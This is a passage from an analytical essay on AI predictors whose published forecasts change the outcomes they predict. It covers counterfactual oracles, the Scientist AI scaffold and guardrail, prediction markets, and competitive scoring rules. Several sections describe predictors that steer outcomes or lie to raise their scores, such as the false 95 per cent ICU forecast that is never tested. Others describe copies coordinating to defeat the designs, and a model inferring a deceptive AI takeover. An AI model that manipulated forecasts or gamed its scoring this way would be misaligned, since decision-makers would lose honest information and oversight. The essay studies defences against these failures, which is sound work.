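The forecast of 0.5 is slightly wrong once the newspaper prints it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated a larger error in a small experiment, in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

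The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error on them fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. A company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden got a published forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Because the forecast's influence has a slope of only 0.6, 10.5 was the only self-consistent answer, so the method lost accuracy on a question that had no ambiguity to remove.

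Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because anyone who asks knows that they will read it, which makes the premise false. He prefers to ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer, treating its release as an intervention, and to deal with the possibility that several answers fit.

The objection is right about a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive tomorrow, after everyone has seen the newspaper. It is weaker for a regulator deciding whether to step in. In the Covid example, where no single published forecast can be accurate, the counterfactual forecast is that many infections are certain. Policymakers respond by imposing distancing, and the wave never comes. The forecast was completely wrong about what happened, but it gave them the information they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also notes that people who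 ask about future risks want warnings that prove false because people act on them. In Armstrong's charity example, where the donor gives a pound less than the forecast, the counterfactual forecast is £1 million and the charity receives £999,999 instead of nothing.

The answer also depends on what people do when the software hides a forecast. If a gap in the newspaper alarms depositors, the chance of a run in the hidden cases may be 0.7, and the predictor will learn to output 0.7. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when they haven't seen the forecast.

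Boeken and colleagues suggest a different wording of the question, which names the reaction instead of removing it. In the Covid example, the predictor gives two forecasts, that many infections are certain without distancing and that they are impossible with it. Policymakers read both and choose distancing, and both forecasts remain correct.

The answer no longer depends on the forecast if the question specifies a decision and the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. A newspaper forecasting a bank run could give the chance of a run with and without a government guarantee of deposits, but depositors would react to those numbers too. To remove that effect, the question would have to specify how many people withdraw their money, which comes close to specifying whether there is a run. A forecast about the option nobody chose is also hard to check.

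### How other forecasts bring the regress back

Repeating the question is the easiest way to undo random erasure. Suppose that whenever the software hides a forecast, the newspaper asks the same predictor again until it gets a forecast it can print. Every hidden forecast p is then followed by a published one from the same model, so the chance of a run in the scored cases is f(p). Training moves the forecast towards f(p), and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct again.

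Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking a second predictor has a similar effect. If the second answers 0.5 and the newspaper prints that answer, the first should answer about 0.476. With ten predictors in reserve, the first should answer about 0.12, because each adds another round, much as in the sequence of oracles described earlier.

This can easily happen in ordinary use. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and therefore to rephrase or split up any question whose answer was hidden. The newspaper could prevent this by using one draw for every version of a question, and by not asking again when the draw hides the answers.

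It has less control over other people's forecasts. Suppose a second newspaper has its own counterfactual oracle. When the first newspaper hides its forecast a, depositors still read the second one's forecast b, so the first predictor learns to answer f(b). The second learns to answer f(a). Both are correct only if

a = f(b) and b = f(a).

For the bank, this happens only when both newspapers answer 0.1, both answer 0.6 or both answer 0.9. Rubi and Johannes make the same argument about two AI companies that forecast semiconductor prices. Their conclusion that only self-consistent forecasts can be in equilibrium is true for the bank but not in general. If f(p) = 1 − p, for example, one newspaper can answer 0.3 and the other 0.7. Neither number is self-consistent, but each newspaper is accurate whenever its own forecast is the hidden one.

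This doesn't require unusual ability either, but the second newspaper's forecast must have a lot of influence. Suppose that when the first newspaper hides its forecast, the chance of a run is halfway between 0.5 and f(b), because only some depositors follow the second newspaper. If both newspapers use copies of one model, only one answer fits, about 0.47. For this bank, several answers can fit only if the second newspaper's forecast has at least about 92 per cent of its full influence.

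A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points to a possible fix, in which all the forecasters use the same random draw. If each newspaper uses its own draw to hide its forecast once in a hundred cases, two newspapers hide theirs together once in 10,000 cases, and ten practically never do. With a shared draw, all ten hide them once in a hundred cases. But competitors would have to agree to this, and one popular forecaster who refused could spoil it.

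*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a less direct way for a forecast to affect the outcome. Even if nobody sees the forecast, another AI system may predict what it would have been, and people may act on that prediction. Working out another model's exact answer would normally take a very capable system, but if the newspaper uses a public model, any depositor can ask it the same question.

Similar predictors might also coordinate without communicating. Suppose the first newspaper's model predicts that the second newspaper's copy will match its answer. Choosing its own answer then amounts to choosing the published one, so a model that maximises its score would again answer 1, even though its own forecast might stay hidden. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues more generally that predictors that choose answers this way could defeat the counterfactual design.

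This risk requires a model that both maximises its score and treats its own choice as determining what its copies will do, so it applies only to very capable systems, if any. Training on the hidden cases would also push the exaggerated forecast back towards 0.9 but, like ordinary online training, wouldn't remove a preference for 0.9 over 0.1.

### Asking about a world without predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that the question probably has to exclude all powerful AI systems, because hiding one forecast leaves the others in place. Excluding only the predictor isn't enough because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, people in such a world would still want a forecast and would build another predictor to get one.

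A world where nobody can build a predictor is very different from ours. It might still produce useful research, they write, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Commenters on an early version of the erasure idea warned that once governments and businesses depend on predictors, the answer to every question about a world without them may be that the economy crashes. It is also unclear what counts as a predictor, since human forecasters can start bubbles and bank runs too.

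There is also no obvious way to train a model to answer such questions. Software can hide a forecast at random and record the outcome, but it can't observe outcomes in a world that doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes therefore suggest imagining a simple stand-in for the predictor that always gives the same probabilities. If the stand-in gives 0.3 for the bank, the answer is f(0.3) = 0.246. That is a single answer about a world close to ours, but it depends heavily on the choice of stand-in, since one that gives 0.9 makes the answer 0.9.

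Developers who can't train for a hypothetical world where people ignore the predictor may describe that world in the prompt instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that the model may then infer that something strange has happened, since people rarely ignore a powerful predictor.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people ignoring the forecast for ordinary reasons, and 1 in a million to a deceptive AI having taken over and made sure that nobody reads it. If the prompt includes the statement that nobody read the forecast, the probability of a takeover rises to 1 in 11, and the model may describe what would happen under that AI.

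A public commitment to hide forecasts at random makes the ordinary explanation for a hidden forecast much more likely. If the newspaper hides one forecast in a hundred, the probability that a hidden forecast is due to a takeover falls to about 1 in 10,000. If it hides only one in a million, chance and a takeover are equally likely explanations, so hiding forecasts very rarely preserves more answers but makes each hidden forecast stronger evidence of a takeover. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the commitment as only a partial solution, because the model has only evidence that the draw was random and may assign some probability to a deceptive AI having rigged it.

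Only a sophisticated model is likely to infer a takeover, but milder inferences of the same kind could occur in ordinary use. A model told that nobody will read tomorrow's forecast may infer that the newspaper has closed or that the bank has already failed.

### Asking only about the past

A forecast can't change an event that is already over. If a predictor's training data end in June and developers finish building it in September, the newspaper can ask it whether a particular bank suffered a run in July. An earlier model's forecast may have helped cause that run, but that forecast is now fixed, so if the newspaper printed 0.9 in July, the right answer is 0.9.

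This removes the ambiguity, but the newspaper wants to know about next month. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore also considers questions about a past that went differently. For example, the newspaper could describe the bank's latest accounts and ask what would have happened if a bank had published them in 1995, when no depositor could consult an AI forecaster. The answer would again be a no-forecast probability, but for depositors with 1995 habits.

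The model may have learned from its training data that no such bank existed in 1995 and so treat the description as fiction. Hubinger and his co-authors found slight evidence that dates affect whether a model treats a text as authentic. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with an earlier date. The effect was inconsistent, and it involved future dates rather than altered history.

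Two other failures can occur only if the model reasons about its own situation. It might wrongly conclude that it is in the past and that its forecast could therefore still affect events. Or it might consider only histories that lead to its own existence, and so predict a past in which somebody builds it. That would bring back the predictor that the question was meant to exclude.

### The market report has no version without its author

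Hiding the forecast helps with the bank because the forecast affects the bank only through its readers. It doesn't help with the market report, which the model writes itself. If the investment firm hides the forecast but still lets the model write the report, f(p) still equals p and every answer is correct. If the firm also stops the model from writing the report, or if the question is about a world without predictors, there is no report and so no outcome to predict or score.

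The firm could instead have an analyst write the report whenever the draw hides the model's forecast. If the analyst is gloomy 70 per cent of the time, the model learns to answer 0.7. The occasional editor had the same effect, but it was much weaker because every month counted. If only the analyst's months count, the model loses 0.25 points by answering 0.2 instead of 0.7, compared with 0.000025 when every month counted.

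Christiano's version of the method trains a system on randomly chosen cases to predict what a human would have said if asked. It gives the question a definite answer by changing who writes the report rather than by hiding the forecast. The model predicts what an analyst would write, and if it writes its own report by drawing from the same probabilities, its prediction is also a correct forecast of that report. The firm has to pay an analyst to write one report in a hundred, and it gets a model that imitates analysts even where it had hoped for something better.

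## Can people or explicit code choose among the consistent answers instead?

Hiding the forecast, or giving the report a different author, produces a single answer by changing the question. Developers who want to keep the original question, about a bank whose depositors will read the newspaper, can have the predictor work out what would follow each possible forecast, then let people or ordinary code choose which one to print. Yoshua Bengio, Oliver Richardson and colleagues, several at the research organisation LawZero, propose this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* as part of a design called Scientist AI. The paper sets out requirements and proves what follows from them, but reports no trained system.

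### Asking about each possible forecast

The design separates what the predictor believes from what the scaffold releases. The predictor, Q, takes a question y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). The scaffold may release that number, a different number or no forecast at all. Q's model of the world includes the release as a variable, so the scaffold can ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints q:

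Q(y | x, do(release q)).

As in the prize game, "do" marks an intervention, which gives Q no evidence about the past. The paper suggests training Q for such questions by setting up toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, then adding the results to the training data.

A forecast q is self-consistent if q = Q(y | x, do(release q)). If Q is accurate, the right-hand side is f(q), so the scaffold can find the self-consistent answers by trying one number after another. Trying every whole percentage takes 101 questions. The table below shows some of the results for the bank. The last column shows how much each forecast raises the log-odds of a run compared with printing nothing.

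| Newspaper prints | Chance of a run | Self-consistent? | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.500 | – | – |
| 0 | 0.081 | No | None |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | Yes | None |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | No | None |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | Yes | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | Yes | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.946 | No | 2.86 |

The scaffold then chooses among the self-consistent answers using written criteria that outsiders can audit. One criterion the paper allows is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of an event the designers have marked as harmful. If that event is a bank run, the newspaper prints 0.1.

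A guardrail also withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would block forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9. If a bank's only self-consistent answer were 0.9, the newspaper would print nothing and the chance of a run would stay at 0.5. This assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding a forecast is risky need a separate analysis.

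### How the details of the rule change the forecast

If the code only minimised the chance of a run, it would print 0, and the real chance would be 8.1 per cent. Requiring self-consistency raises the real chance to 10 per cent, but the number the newspaper prints is then correct.

The code would have to accept near misses, because Q's estimates contain errors. Suppose it accepts any forecast within 2.5 percentage points of the resulting chance. Every whole percentage from 7 to 14 and from 50 to 95 then passes. If the code picks the one with the lowest chance of a run, it prints 7 per cent when the resulting chance is 9. It shades the forecast within the tolerance, as a score-maximiser would, though it does so to make a run less likely. The designers could avoid most of this distortion by having the code first find the closest match in each range and then compare harms only between those matches.

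Errors in Q can also remove answers from the list. If Q underestimates the chance of a run by 2.3 points everywhere, the two upper answers disappear and the scaffold finds only one, near 0.07.

When no self-consistent answer exists, the paper suggests releasing a forecast whose error is about as small as possible. In the Covid example, if the forecast is 0.5, the wave is certain and the error is 0.5. A forecast of 0.501 triggers distancing, which prevents the wave, so the error is 0.501. Minimizing error therefore causes the wave in exchange for a 0.001 gain in accuracy. A rule that put avoiding harm first would select 0.501 and prevent the wave.

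The designers also have to define harm. A regulator who thinks a failing bank should close early might count a delayed run as worse than an immediate one, and the same code could then output 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm, and call this a very difficult question.

### Keeping the predictor out of the choice

People can inspect the scaffold's choice only if Q isn't already steering the choice through its answers. Two parts of the design are meant to prevent this steering.

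One is the form of the training data. Most text, such as a statement in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, enters only as a record that somebody made a claim, with its source and date. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter as facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, Q must also consider whether it is true, so it learns to assign probabilities to facts that nobody has recorded directly. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

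This approach directly addresses the problem of a predictor that falls back on what an AI would say. The newspaper can ask whether the bank will suffer a run, and the predictor then treats stories about AI only as evidence of what people have written. The approach doesn't help choose between 0.1 and 0.9, because printing either one would make it true. It also depends on reliably sorting an enormous amount of text, and the paper specifies what the sorting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

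The other part is consequence-invariance, the rule against training on the effects of released forecasts. LawZero compares a predictor without this rule to a footballer who must forecast Brazil's World Cup result while playing for Brazil. The player can forecast a defeat and lose on purpose. Training under the rule never rewards that strategy.

The formal version is a symmetry under relabellings of future events that leave the past alone and exchange only futures that were equally likely under the prior, meaning the beliefs the system starts from. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, it treats a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures' labels would reverse which predictors it favoured. The paper proves that the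 ideal target, the Bayesian posterior (the prior updated on all the data), has this symmetry, but acknowledges that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

One of its examples shows how much this leaves open. A marker moves one step at a time along a number line. The chance that it steps right equals the released forecast of a right step, but stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent, as with the market report. Since left and right are symmetrical, an invariant predictor must forecast 0.5 at zero, and if it forecasts 0.7 at position 5, it must forecast 0.3 at position −5, so it can't draw the marker towards +10 from both sides.

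But the predictor can draw the marker towards zero from both sides, and the symmetry doesn't determine whether the forecast at position 5 should be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. So consequence-invariance rules out some kinds of steering but doesn't select an answer. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues add that the example assumes a prior under which every release is equally likely. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to one self-consistent forecast, a predictor that gave that forecast would also have been invariant.

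### Does the predictor have a single right answer to aim for?

Bengio and colleagues claim that only the scaffold's choice is ambiguous. This is correct for every question that names a release, since the answer is f(q). A plain question, which names no release, also has one answer once the prior is fixed, but that answer depends on what Q predicts the scaffold will do. The paper doesn't work through this case, so the following analysis of the design is not one of its results.

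For the bank, the plain answer is the same kind of average that a predictor gets by guessing its own forecast:

Q(run) = Σ P(release q) · f(q) + P(no release) · 0.5.

Different expectations give very different answers:

| What Q expects the newspaper to print | Plain answer | Chance of a run if the newspaper prints that answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| Any number, all equally likely | 0.489 | 0.462 |
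| 0.1 four times in five, otherwise 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Each consistent answer is the correct posterior for some prior. Data can't determine which prior is right, because the dataset is complete before Q's first release. Q can learn only from records of similar systems.

If Q expects the scaffold to release the plain answer a unchanged, then a must satisfy a = f(a), and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all fit again. The regress is now in the predictor's prior instead of its output. The paper is unclear about whether this could happen. Its definition of a harmful release describes q as the scaffold's solution to the consistency equation, but its definition of the guarded system, which its main safety theorem covers, sets q equal to the plain answer.

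A reader of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, objected that a powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, even without hidden goals. The 2026 design accepts that Q would probably have such hypotheses, since its formal language includes a variable for every release.

Bengio and colleagues would probably reply that the scaffold should never release a plain answer to such a question without first checking what effect the release would have. They could add that the dependence on the prior is already known, and that a broad prior leads to an unremarkable average like 0.489, which nobody chose for its effects. This is a good reply in the bank's case, because the scaffold can ask all 101 questions and ignore the plain answer.

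The reply is weaker when the release that matters belongs to another system. Suppose the newspaper asks about a bank two years from now, when depositors will be reading a later model's forecasts. Fixing this year's release doesn't fix the later model's. The newspaper can ask what would happen if the later model's forecast were r, but somebody still has to supply r. The same gap can appear within one newspaper, because the guardrail fixes the release for only one question. A forecast that the bank will survive, printed on another page, could still affect depositors. The research paper leaves the interaction of several predictors to future work.

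If the later model's developers have committed in writing to releasing the self-consistent answer with the lowest risk, Q can infer that r will be 0.1 and answer 0.1. Without such a commitment, Q has to average over the answers the later model might give.

For the market report, checking each release doesn't narrow the choice. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could recover word-by-word probabilities from Scientist AI, so a scaffold could use it to write by predicting text, although it isn't designed for that. If the report were written this way, every forecast p of a gloomy report would be self-consistent, and the harm criterion alone would determine the choice. If the designers had marked a fall in share prices as harmful, the firm would publish a cheerful report every month, whatever the figures were.

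A better way to write the report is to separate facts from claims. The scaffold can ask whether profits fell and whether orders rose, then compose the report from the answers. The report would depend on the state of the economy, so a forecast of the report would have a right answer.

### Is the whole system then an agent?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* objects to choosing forecasts for their results. If developers could specify which outcomes are desirable, they could reward predictions that bring those outcomes about, but they would then be "effectively just building an agent". Scientist AI makes the choice in the scaffold instead of in the predictor's training, but the combined system still has the parts of a planner: a set of actions (the forecasts it could print), a model of their consequences (Q) and a goal (less harm).

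Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if Q isn't, but they argue that its agency is in code that people can read and change, unlike a preference hidden in a network's weights. An auditor can look at the table for the bank, see that the rule picked 0.1 because that answer makes a run least likely, and change the rule if that seems wrong.

This defence gets weaker as the number of candidates grows. With three self-consistent numbers, the code has little influence over the world, and a person could check every option. With a million candidate reports, an auditor can still read the code's rule but can't foresee which report it will select.

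A large search also tends to pick candidates whose harm the predictor underestimates. Suppose all the candidates are equally harmful, but Q's estimates of the log-odds of harm have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the lowest of three estimates will be about 0.4 too low, and the lowest of a million will be about 2.4 too low, so in the second case the true odds of harm will be roughly 11 times the estimated odds.

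This matters for the paper's safety argument, which relies on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its illustration, Q acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each mistake occurred independently in one predictor in a hundred, the chance of getting a predictor that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. But a search for the candidate that looks least harmful doesn't need Q's errors to be coordinated, because it can select candidates whose harm Q underestimates. The paper excludes agentic scaffolds from its guarantee, along with harm from honest mistakes. Designers who want the guarantee to be relevant to a scaffold should therefore give it few candidates, and shouldn't find those candidates by searching for low estimates of harm.

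Heitzig agrees that the ambiguity in this design lies in the scaffold. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities, so that the code no longer chooses among the answers. But the depositors would still be choosing, because they would react to the set as they react to a single number. The set therefore has to be accurate about that reaction too.

### Markets of many small traders

Scientist AI relies on training to make Q answer honestly. Other researchers assume that predictors will try to maximise their scores, and look for arrangements in which honest answers score highest.

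Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market. Each trader i submits a forecast pᵢ and has a weight wᵢ, which represents its share of the money. The market price p is the weighted average, the event happens with probability f(p), and a proper scoring rule scores each trader separately. A trader can improve its score by being accurate or by moving the price, but its influence on the price is only wᵢ. In equilibrium, a trader whose forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 therefore satisfies

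pᵢ − f(p) = wᵢ · f′(p) · G′(pᵢ)/G″(pᵢ).

This is the earlier formula for a score-maximiser's error, multiplied by the trader's weight. It explains why Oesterheld and colleagues find nearly self-consistent prices when every weight is small.

The market doesn't determine which self-consistent answer results, though. With the quadratic score and 100 equal traders, the bank still has an equilibrium near each of the three original answers, including 0.6, at prices of about 0.097, 0.595 and 0.907. A trader who expects one of these prices can't do much to bring about another.

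One rich trader can make the price inaccurate. Suppose a single trader has half the total weight and the rest is split among very small traders. In one equilibrium, the large trader forecasts 1, the price is about 0.97, and the true chance of a run is about 0.935. The small traders all forecast 0.935, so a reader would do better to use one of their forecasts than the price. The analysis also assumes that every trader knows f, which real traders don't.

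### Making predictors compete

A pair of predictors can remove the incentive to influence outcomes without a crowd of traders. Suppose the newspaper prints one predictor's forecast, p. Another predictor sees p and makes its own forecast, which stays hidden until the month is over. The newspaper pays the first predictor its own quadratic score minus its rival's. The rival does best by answering f(p), so the first predictor's expected payment is

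−(p − f(p))².

A predictor no longer gains by printing 1, because a more predictable run benefits both predictors equally and the benefit cancels. Only the penalty for being wrong remains, and it is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A score-maximiser would now print one of these self-consistent answers but have no reason to prefer any of them, so somebody else still has to choose among the three.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses competition of this kind to let a person choose. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A score-maximising predictor answers exactly 70 per cent, so these patients get no extra care and most die. The predictor's expected quadratic score is −0.13, whereas any higher forecast would score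 −0.41 or worse.

Asking for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem if there is only one predictor. If it gives honest forecasts, the unit provides the care and the predictor scores −0.16. If it falsely forecasts that 95 per cent of patients will die with the care, the unit withholds the care, so that forecast is never tested. The predictor is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90 per cent without the care, and gets a better score of −0.09.

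Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose both tell the lie. Either one can do better by truthfully saying that 20 per cent die with the care. If the unit judges each option by its most favourable forecast, it gives the care. The honest predictor then scores −0.16 and the liar −0.72, so the honest one's reward is the difference, 0.56. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium here, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can do this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

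Hudson also tested the idea on small networks, in a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. Competition could also remove manipulation from networks that had already learned it. In one version, where the competing forecasts differed slightly, this worked faster than removing the reward for influence.

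A regulator could combine this with the scaffold's table. The actions would be the numbers the newspaper might print, and two competing predictors would privately forecast the chance of a run after each one. The regulator would then choose among the self-consistent numbers. The predictors would forecast honestly for the printed number, because their scores depend on what happens after it is printed. They have less incentive to be accurate in the other rows, where a small error doesn't lower a predictor's score, although Hudson shows that a rival can gain from a large one.

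The proofs assume that the predictors have the same information. If one predictor has no information and always answers 50 per cent, its quadratic score is −0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from a better-informed rival's score doesn't change the rival's incentives, so the rival would be free to manipulate the decision again. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but honesty would depend on each copy treating the other's answer as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will always give the same answer, even a false one, their scores always cancel and neither has a reason to be honest.
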